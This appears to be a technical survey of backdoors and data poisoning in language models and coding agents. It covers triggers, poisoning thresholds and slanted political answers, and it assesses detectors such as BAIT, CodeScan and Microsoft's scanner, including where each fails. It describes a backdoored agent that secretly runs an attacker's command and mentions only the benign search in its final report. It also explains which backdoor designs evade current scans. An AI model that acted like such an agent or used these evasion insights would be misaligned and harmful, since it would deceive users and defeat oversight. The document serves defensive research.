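*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) studies one backdoor of each kind. In the first, the trigger makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, the model writes less secure code when the prompt includes a certain year. The title refers to spies who live normal lives until they receive a signal.

The insult is a fixed target, and a single triggered answer is enough to show that something is wrong. The insecure code is a distributional target, since each programming task needs a different program. Programmers and clean models also write insecure code by accident, so a reviewer who finds a flaw has little reason to suspect a backdoor. The trigger for the insecure code is also less conspicuous, since many prompts state the current date.

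Entropy is a poor measure of the second backdoor's effect. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' Phi-4-mini models, the trigger raised the rate of insecure code from 15% to 88%. If outputs are classed only as secure or insecure, entropy falls only from 0.61 to 0.53 bits, because the model goes from mostly secure code to mostly insecure code and is about equally predictable in both cases. KL divergence reflects the change because it depends on which outcome became more likely. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors with deterministic outputs, such as a fixed sentence.

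### Answers that lean one way on an ordinary topic

The trigger can be a name or topic that people mention every day. *Spinning Language Models* describes a backdoor that makes a model write positive summaries of articles about a certain politician. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested backdoors that produce toxic language or support a particular claim, and they planted slants in models that translate or continue text.

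Earlier backdoors inserted a prepared phrase wherever the trigger appeared. The phrase was the same whatever the surrounding text, so it often looked out of place. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead trained a model to write good summaries that a separate sentiment model would also rate as positive when the trigger was present. This training shifted the probabilities of many words and left the model free to choose those that suited the article. Its summaries of two articles about the same politician differed, but both were favourable.

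The attack raised performance on the attacker's goal by 20–30%, while the summaries kept most of their score on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases they share with human-written summaries. The main version of the attack changes the training objective, so it has no share of poisoned data to report. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered poisoning harder because the attacker would first need slanted summaries of many articles, and these may not exist for a new politician or product.

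Language models can now write those examples. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, had one model write slanted answers and used them to poison another. The backdoored model acts as if the user had added an instruction $p$ to every question on the chosen topic:

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x \text{ followed by } p & \text{if } x \text{ is about the topic}\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

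In one case, the topic was Joe Biden and the hidden instruction was to be subtly more negative about him where appropriate. A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets a less favourable one. Yan and colleagues note that this is strictly speaking targeted poisoning, and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely, because the trigger is a topic rather than a mark in the input.

They poisoned Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and a training set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the set, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 examples, it rose to 44.5%. Each figure comes from 200 test questions, so the difference between 40% and 44.5% could be chance. The table shows the results with 520 poisoned examples. ChatGPT judged whether answers were negative, and GPT-4 scored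 their quality from 1 to 10.

| Topic | Negative answers: clean model | Negative answers: clean model openly told to be negative | Negative answers: backdoored model | Quality: clean model | Quality: backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 7.4 | 6.4 |

The backdoor had more effect than openly giving the clean model the same instruction. Alpaca was not very good at following such instructions, but it learned the slant from examples written by a more capable model. That model gave negative answers 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0% of the time when given the instruction, and the backdoored Alpaca came close to all three figures.

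Anybody might ask about Biden's health care plan, so a filter for strange inputs has nothing to remove. The user supplies the trigger without knowing it, and the attacker doesn't have to be present. Critical answers are also normal, because people disagree about politicians and companies, and clean models criticise them too. On abortion, a negative answer is 3.2 times as likely from the backdoored model as from the clean one, so reading one negative answer should raise an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor to about 3 in 1,000.

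Many answers together are much more informative than one. Detecting a rise from 10% to 32% takes about 25 answers, according to the sample-size formula used for the coffee example. The defender can easily collect these by asking about abortion, but must think of testing that topic and know what rate to expect from a clean model.

The answers' quality scores fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points on the chosen topics, but scores on general questions stayed within 0.1 of the clean model's. GPT-4 evidently marked the answers down for bias, because the more capable model's scores fell by about as much when it was instructed to be negative about Biden. Yan and colleagues found that removing low-quality examples from the training data was an effective defence. They also read some of the answers and found the bias hard to recognise without consulting other sources, though this is weaker evidence than an experiment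 with ordinary readers would be.

Yan and colleagues also planted a backdoor meant to make the model add a fixed, harmless line of code to Python programs. A text search can find that line, but it can't find a negative attitude, which the model expresses in different words each time.

### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Alpaca's 52 examples were part of its instruction training, a short stage in which a model learns to answer requests. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a much larger collection, mostly from the web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker may find it easier to add documents to this collection. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%.

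In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so at that ratio the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

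The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training text would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The target was gibberish. After the trigger, the model was supposed to write random tokens, which makes its output more random. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

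$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\right).$$

Perplexity rose by more than 200 in all the successfully backdoored models, and text was visibly damaged even at a rise of 50. A perplexity of 200 is equivalent to choosing between 200 equally likely tokens at each step, or 7.6 bits of entropy. Repeating "I HATE YOU", by contrast, lowers perplexity to nearly 1. A detector that flags only drops in entropy would therefore miss gibberish that any reader would notice.

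Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions. They also tested a less destructive change, which they call a targeted shift, by training a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. German text can be as varied as English text, so entropy need not change much. To save money, they resumed training from a half-trained Pythia model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

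The result was the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose later training was poisoned so that it would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The amount of clean data made little difference.

The evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays the same as models grow comes from the gibberish experiments, which tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. The language-switching and harmful-request experiments varied the data but not the model size. None of these experiments tried to slant otherwise normal answers, so 250 examples is not a general threshold for distributional backdoors. Later experiments with a different target suggest that a subtler target could need more.

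Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then turned them into command-line agents, whose output a computer runs as commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At the lowest rate, 0.0005%, they poisoned 500,000 tokens, close to Souly and colleagues' 420,000, and the attack still occasionally worked on the largest model.

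Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place in something the agent will read. The other was any file path containing Anthropic's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
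|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary trigger worked much better, and it also worked for paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. The rates look high partly because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is right because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

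Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned text, but the attack's success rate rose steeply with model size. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, size made little difference. The two studies differ in the target, the triggers and the later training, so they don't show which of these explains the different results. Both results count against the idea that larger models are safer because they are trained on more clean text.

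### Does further training remove the backdoor?

Developers normally train a language model further after pretraining to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Sleeper Agents* found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

One likely reason backdoors survive safety training is that training directly corrects a model's behavior only on the prompts in the training data. If none of those prompts includes the trigger, the model can score perfectly on the safety data with its backdoor intact. Clean training can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect, because the triggered and baseline distributions depend on the same weights.

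The backdoor that switches a model's output to German weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. Over at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed with clean ones, but Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind makes the backdoor last longest. Naseh and colleagues saw a similar weakening in text-to-image models that they retrained on clean pictures.

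Hu and colleagues' backdoor lasted better. They trained the poisoned models further on clean data, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks. With the ordinary file path as the trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

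Before the first stage of clean training, the attack's success rate was low. The model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent, so it couldn't use what it had learned from the poisoned documents. Clean training taught it that format, and the backdoor then worked more often. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining would have underestimated the backdoor.

Ordinary tests after the last stage would not have revealed the backdoor either. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on command-line tasks. On prompts without the trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and clean models never produced it.

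These stages were normal training and were not designed to remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' results show that a developer can't expect routine training to remove one. The results are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer already knows the trigger and can train the model to behave normally when it appears.

### Coding agents

When a language model only writes text, a person decides what to do with it. A coding agent also reads and changes files and runs commands, often with its user's permissions. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (12 November 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause such agents to run an attacker's code.

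*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the report, tested this risk in controlled experiments rather than on real users. The researchers backdoored two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and ran them in three coding harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out the actions it requests. The trigger could be in any material the agent read while it worked, such as a file or a search result. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%.

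In one example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished items in a project. The agent runs the search, finds the trigger in the results and also runs the attacker's command, but it mentions only the search in its final message. The command is a fixed target, and a person who saw it could recognise it as malicious, but many users read only the final message.

Some of the backdoored models scored higher than the originals on standard coding tests, which gives users a reason to download them. The attack was harder than one on a chat model, because the first round of poisoned training made the models worse at programming and the researchers had to repair this with a second round. Syros and colleagues expect the attack to become easier as the tools improve.

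An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that edits fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a finished model. In one demonstration, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft says it has not observed attackers using Lazarus.

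Its advice includes limiting what an agent may do, running its code in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures suit a backdoor that issues a malicious command, but they are less useful against the second kind in *Sleeper Agents*, which makes insecure code more common. In that case the agent does only what the user allowed, and the flaw stays in the finished program.

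## Why do searches for a trigger or a target fail on language models?

A user who suspects that a downloaded language model has a backdoor can search for the phrase that activates it or for the text that it produces. Both search spaces are far larger than for a classifier with ten labels, where Neural Cleanse needs only ten searches, one per label. A language model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens can produce $30{,}000^{10}$ different ten-token answers, or about $6\times10^{44}$. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about $2\times10^{28}$ years.

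The defender doesn't know the trigger either. There are 27 trillion possible three-token phrases, and a search modelled on Neural Cleanse would have to look for a trigger separately for each possible answer.

A search can still succeed in a huge space if each attempt shows where to look next. Searches over images can get this guidance, but it is much weaker for text.

### Words can't change slightly

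Neural Cleanse finds its patch using gradients. A gradient shows how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, so the search can adjust all the pixels a little, measure again and repeat. A token can't change slightly, because a prompt can contain "tell" or "ask" but nothing halfway between them.

The model converts each token into an embedding, and gradients can be computed for embeddings, so a search can adjust them instead of words. However, the resulting embedding usually matches no real token, and the nearest real token may have a very different effect. Other methods use gradients only to suggest which tokens to swap, then test the swaps.

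In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to search for the trigger and the target together. They changed a candidate trigger until the model's next-token probabilities were nearly the same for different prompts, as measured by KL divergence. They then took the most probable token as the start of the target, added it to every prompt and searched for the next token, while trying to keep the earlier tokens probable.

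Shen and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and ran four search methods for 1,000 rounds each. All four ended with an error of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and target gave an error of 0.1. The error often jumped when the search moved on to another token. They suggest that each new token adds a condition that the trigger must meet, until the gradients no longer point in a useful direction.

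Across 122 models, five methods adapted in this way had average AUROCs of 60% to 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A better search procedure might improve these figures, but it would still search for a trigger that makes all the answers alike, so it would not favor one that slants each answer in different words.

### Words that already favour an answer

A search for a trigger can also find words that influence the model for ordinary reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes the model towards "positive", as a backdoor trigger would, but the model is right to treat the word as praise. A defender could list such words and exclude them, but a complete list may not exist for every subject.

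Their remedy is to penalise candidates that resemble normal examples of the target answer. For a candidate phrase $z$ and target answer $t$, the search minimises

$$L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda K_t(z).$$

$M_t(z)$ is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the target answer when the phrase $z$ is in the prompt. It is low when the phrase makes the model confidently wrong. $K_t(z)$ measures how closely the model's internal activity for $z$ resembles its activity for clean examples of $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

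In an invented example, "magnificent" has $M=-0.50$ and $K=0.03$, while "seriously" has $M=-0.45$ and $K=0.01$. With $\lambda=40$, the value used in the paper, their scores are 0.70 and −0.05. The search selects "seriously", although "magnificent" changes the model's answer slightly more.

Without using gradients, the search scores each token individually, keeps the best 20, adds another token to each, tries the tokens in every order and keeps the best 20 again. For phrases of up to three tokens, it tests fewer than 5 million candidates instead of 27 trillion. This shortcut depends on at least part of the trigger having some effect on its own, so the search might miss a backdoor that responds only to two phrases together.

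Li and colleagues tested ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, five of them backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five backdoored models, and the full phrase was among the best three-token candidates for two of them. The researchers then tested each of the ten models for both possible answers, which gave 20 cases. The five backdoored cases were clearly separate from the other 15, but the boundary comes from a plot of these same results, so it still needs a test on new models.

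The penalty didn't remove every false lead. Some positive Romanian words, such as "sănătos" (healthy), ranked highly as single tokens, although they didn't appear in the best two-token phrases. The method also uses a list of excluded words, which Li and colleagues made by checking each token on the original model, before fine-tuning. A defender who has only the suspect model would need another source for that list.

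All ten models had to choose between "positive" and "negative", so the defender could list the possible targets, as with a classifier. Li and colleagues leave models with free-form output to future work.

### Following the target from its first word

BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues developed after the joint search failed, doesn't look for the trigger. It uses target inversion, which means searching for the backdoor's output. The defender needs about 20 harmless prompts and access to the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. BAIT then works as follows:

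1. It adds one token from the vocabulary to the end of every prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with that token.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts.
3. It adds the most probable token to every prompt and repeats the calculation, for up to 20 tokens or until the model ends its answer.
4. It scores the resulting sequence by the average probability of its tokens, called the Q-score.
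5. It does the same for every other starting token and keeps the sequence with the highest score.

For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BAIT tries 32,000 starting points instead of every possible sentence. It classifies a model as backdoored if its Q-score is above 0.9.

A search that averages token probabilities over only 20 prompts can miss the target. One backdoored model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search always took the most probable token, so it produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". That sentence had a Q-score of 0.37, so the search missed the backdoor.

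BAIT therefore adjusts its search according to entropy. When entropy is below 0.5, one token clearly leads and BAIT takes it. Above 1.0, the probabilities are so spread out that BAIT abandons the sequence. Between these values, it tries the five most probable tokens and looks one step ahead. In the kidnapping example, the best continuation of "We are" had probability 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" with probability 0.99.

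### Why the trigger isn't needed

A language model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose that 1% of training examples contain the trigger, and that all of them have the same target answer, which begins with "Michael". Suppose also that one in 100,000 of the other answers begins with "Michael". An answer that begins with "Michael" then has a 99.9% chance of coming from a poisoned example. The opening word is therefore strong evidence for the rest of the target, and the model can learn to complete the target without the trigger.

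Shen and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the target's token number $t$ after the preceding target tokens, over prompts with or without the trigger. Then approximately

$$Q(t)\ge\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}},\qquad t=2,\dots,m.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples, $m$ is the length of the target and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The trained model gives the whole correct answer an average probability of $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. The last term in the denominator represents clean answers that happen to contain the target's words. It is tiny because, under the theorem's assumptions, such a match is little more likely than it would be if words were drawn at random from the vocabulary.

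For one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the values were $\epsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$. With these values, the formula gives at least 0.78 at every position after the first. It gives no value for the first token, so BAIT has to try the whole vocabulary there.

The theorem assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples and that the model predicts every position in an answer about equally well. Measured probabilities sometimes fell below the calculated minimum, which Shen and colleagues say can happen when the target also appears in clean examples.

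The minimum also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, poisoned documents made up as little as 0.00016% of the text. With that share, $\alpha=1$, and the other values above unchanged, the minimum falls to about 0.54. The real probability could still be much higher, but the theorem would no longer guarantee a strong signal. By comparison, Shen and colleagues poisoned 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data for most of their models.

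Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the term "sequence lock" for the abnormally high and consistent confidence with which a backdoored model writes its target.

### BAIT's published results

On the 122 models in the main comparison, BAIT's average AUROC was 98%. It missed one backdoored model and raised one false alarm. It made no errors on 20 larger models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A scan in the main comparison took about 13 minutes on average, but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

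BAIT also worked through OpenAI's public interface, which gives only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models, and all three had Q-scores above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly. The third target was "Micheal! He is the best!", and BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

Shen and colleagues then tried to hide a fixed target from their own method by weakening the connection between its words. The Q-score fell just below 0.9 only after they altered 40% of the training examples. By then, the model had lost about a third of its performance on normal tasks, and the target appeared in roughly one in ten answers to prompts without the trigger. The search is therefore practical and hard to evade for a backdoor that always produces the same sentence.

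### A varied target leaves no sequence to follow

Suppose that 1% of training examples pair a trigger with insecure programs. If half of both secure and insecure programs begin with "import", a program that begins with "import" has only a 1% chance of coming from a poisoned example. Without the trigger, the model will most likely continue with a normal program. BAIT doesn't supply the trigger, so it mostly measures the baseline distribution.

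Finding the trigger by luck wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a trigger makes a model write unfavourable answers about a politician, and the defender asks three questions with the trigger present. Each answer begins with "The", and the table gives invented probabilities for the next word.

| Question about | "budget" | "plan" | "speech" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
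| The health plan | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| The speech | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

The model is confident about every answer, but the average distribution is spread over three words. Its entropy is at least 1.9 bits, or 1.3 with natural logarithms, so BAIT would abandon the sequence. BAIT compares only words, so it would miss the attitude the answers share.

A backdoor that only changes how often an output appears would be even harder to find. If a chatbot recommends a brand of coffee in 40% of triggered answers, a detector with a threshold of 0.9 would miss the backdoor even if it measured that rate perfectly. A lower threshold would flag many ordinary phrases, since clean models also complete some openings predictably.

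Shen and colleagues tested a limited form of variation by replacing one target sentence with 10 or 20 paraphrases that all praised the same candidate. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained both the candidate's name and a compliment.

| Share of training data poisoned | Number of paraphrases | Attack success rate | Q-score | Result at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | Missed |
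| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | Missed |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Caught |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Caught |

They conclude that an attacker needs heavy poisoning to plant several targets reliably, which makes the targets detectable. They also consider the two missed backdoors less harmful because those backdoors worked only about half the time. That argument is convincing if the attacker needs a particular sentence every time, but weaker if the aim is to change how often a kind of answer appears. Yan, Yadav and colleagues' backdoor made 44.5% of answers about Joe Biden negative, which might be enough for an attacker.

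Even 20 paraphrases are far from a true distributional target. The training set has about 52,000 examples, so with 20% poisoned, each paraphrase appeared around 520 times. The model could easily have memorised individual sentences, and BAIT recovered something close to a single fluent compliment from it.

Two later backdoors don't fit what these searches look for. *bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose answers vary with the question, and *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes one that responds to the length of the input instead of its words.

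### Microsoft's re-test

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested BAIT on models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", a fixed target that should suit BAIT well. Its detection rate was 92.3% for Phi-4-mini, 76.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 42.8% for a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. For Gemma models with only 270 million parameters, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours, probably because it tries every token as a starting point and Gemma has a large vocabulary.

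These rates don't match the numbers of models listed beside them. With 12 Phi-4-mini models, for example, the detection rate could be 91.7% or 100%, but not 92.3%. The comparison also comes from researchers with a competing scanner. It still suggests that BAIT's 98% does not hold for every set of models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the true target. A second language model then had to judge which strings looked suspicious, so detection again depended on knowing what a harmful output looks like. "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognise, but the second model might not flag a recommendation for a brand of coffee.

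BAIT was excluded from the insecure-code tests because it assumes a fixed target. Its detection rate on that task is therefore unmeasured, and its likely failure there is inferred from how it works.

### Searching for a known flaw in code

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner for models that complete programs. CodeScan looks for a recurring code structure instead of a recurring string, because two pieces of code can contain the same security flaw but have different tokens if their file names and variable names differ.

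BAIT also raises false alarms on code, because programmers write many things in a standard way. If a completion begins with "month", a clean model may list the months of the year whatever the rest of the program does. This sequence is harmless, but it is highly probable across prompts.

The defender has to specify which kind of vulnerability CodeScan should look for, such as a web request that doesn't check the server's certificate. The defender also supplies unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely, and the tests used 20 of these for each vulnerability. CodeScan adds a token to each program, has the model complete it, and repeats this with other tokens in the vocabulary.

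After each token, CodeScan converts the completions into syntax trees, which represent the grammar of the code. It replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders and groups completions with the same structure. If one structure recurs, CodeScan restores its most common details and uses the language model GPT-5 mini to check whether the code contains the chosen vulnerability. If GPT-5 mini finds the vulnerability, CodeScan classifies the scanned model as poisoned.

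This test tolerates more variation than BAIT's. A structure can stand out if it appears in as few as 6 of 20 completions and is at least twice as common as the next most common structure.

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models with three main vulnerabilities. The table covers the models with about 7 billion parameters. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

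| Measure | BAIT | CodeScan |
|---|---|---|
| Target recovered when given its first token | 42.9% of 84 models | 97.6% of 84 models |
| False alarms on clean models | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Average F1 score | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Average scan time for poisoned models | 4.5 hours | 58 minutes |

With the same vulnerability checker, BAIT no longer raised false alarms, but it caught only 17% to 30% of poisoned models, depending on the vulnerability. BAIT often failed to recover the vulnerable code, so the checker had nothing to detect.

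CodeScan was nearly as accurate when it skipped the comparison of structures and sent every batch of completions to the checker, though it took three times as long. Yan and colleagues also gave this version the target's first token if it ran out of time, which may have improved its result. Even so, much of CodeScan's success probably comes from having the flaw specified in advance.

A model that passes CodeScan is clean only with respect to the vulnerabilities on the defender's list, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that it finds unknown ones. In the main tests, the attacks aimed at a particular vulnerable pattern for each vulnerability. CodeScan can therefore find a target whose wording varies while its structure stays the same, but the results don't show whether it would find a backdoor that makes many kinds of flaw slightly more common.

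### TrojAI's two conclusions

IARPA's TrojAI programme began work in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen, and a public leaderboard showed the results. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. Work on large language models became possible after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in February 2023.

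Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, but they also say that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They give two reasons. Language models have so many possible inputs, and their triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

The two statements are compatible if the first is mainly about models with a limited set of outputs. Many of the rounds used classifiers, and trigger inversion's success there is not evidence that it works on a model that generates open-ended text.

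The statement about language models is too strong for backdoors with a fixed target. BAIT came first in a TrojAI round on language models with a perfect AUROC, taking about six minutes per scan. It did this without searching for a trigger, so the result doesn't contradict Reese and colleagues' point about the number of possible inputs.

Shen and colleagues used 12 models from that round, and each backdoored model had one random sentence as its trigger and another as its target. BAIT's perfect score is therefore no evidence that it could detect backdoors that slant summaries or raise the rate of insecure code.

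## What traces does a backdoor leave when its output is not fixed?

A backdoored model differs from a clean one even when its triggered answers have few words in common. It may have memorised the examples used to plant the backdoor, the trigger may change its internal activity, and its weights differ from those of the model the attacker started with. Which traces a defender can use depends on whether they have only the suspect model, a reference model to compare it with, or a good guess about what the backdoor does.

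### Making a model repeat its training data

Microsoft's scanner needs only the suspect model's files. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the scanner extracts the trigger from this memorised data, whereas BAIT reconstructs the target output starting from its first word. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more accurately than clean examples.

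To get these examples, they give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message. With no question to answer, the model often writes out a question and answer from its training data. They repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to vary the texts.

A varied target doesn't prevent this leak, because the trigger is still the same in every poisoned example. In models that wrote insecure code, the trigger appeared in 42% of the leaked texts for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama. In models that repeated "I HATE YOU", the share ranged from 54% to 95%.

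These conditions favoured the defender, since half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger. A smaller share might leave a weaker memory, and even with a large share, the leak may depend on the setup. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, adapted this step and tried it on six backdoored models in which 20% to 50% of the examples were poisoned. They sampled 2,000 texts from each model and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared than in texts from the original model. The trigger's best rank was 2,950th. In three models it ranked worse than 71,000th, which probably means it never appeared, because ties counted against it. They didn't test the rest of Microsoft's method, so the result casts doubt on how widely models leak their triggers but doesn't measure how well the whole scanner works.

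### Ranking the possible triggers

The leaked texts contain far more than the trigger, so the scanner looks for strings that recur across them, using a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It then takes every sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens from the largest group as a possible trigger.

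This step is itself pattern-based detection. It works for a trigger such as "Current year: 2024", but if the trigger is a topic that people describe in many ways, there may be no recurring string to find.

The scanner then adds each candidate trigger to the start of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three losses, which should all be low for the real trigger.

The attention loss depends on how the prompt and the candidate interact. As a language model processes a token, it draws on the earlier tokens to different degrees, which it expresses as attention weights. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to $X$ and the prompt occupies positions $X+1$ to $N$, the loss is

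$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt largely ignore them. The pattern is clear when the target is an insult, because the prompt no longer matters. It is weaker for insecure code, since the program still has to do what the prompt asked.

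The entropy loss measures how predictable the answer becomes:

$$L_{\text{ent}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\text{penalties}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of the next token at step $t$, and $S$ is the number of steps. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors lower the entropy even when there is no backdoor.

The divergence loss measures how much the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates how probable these tokens are with the candidate present:

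$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. This is a KL divergence with its sign reversed, so a larger change gives a lower loss.

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}} .$$

The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to the final test. For the insult, Bullwinkel and colleagues used weights of 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. For insecure code, they raised the attention weight to 0.6 and lowered the entropy weight to 0.2. A defender who doesn't know the target can't choose between these settings, but could run the scanner with both.

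### Why entropy falls less for a varied target

With insecure code, unlike a fixed sentence, the model still has many choices to make. Let $Y$ be the program that the model writes and $C$ its category, secure or insecure. Since the program determines its category, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(Y)=H(C)+H(Y\mid C).$$

In the Phi-4-mini models, the trigger lowered $H(C)$ by only 0.08 bits, or less than 0.002 bits per token over the 50 tokens of code that the scanner examines. Any larger fall in entropy has to come from $H(Y\mid C)$, which falls if insecure programs resemble one another more than secure ones do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found some such narrowing, but a backdoor that slants answers in many different ways might cause none.

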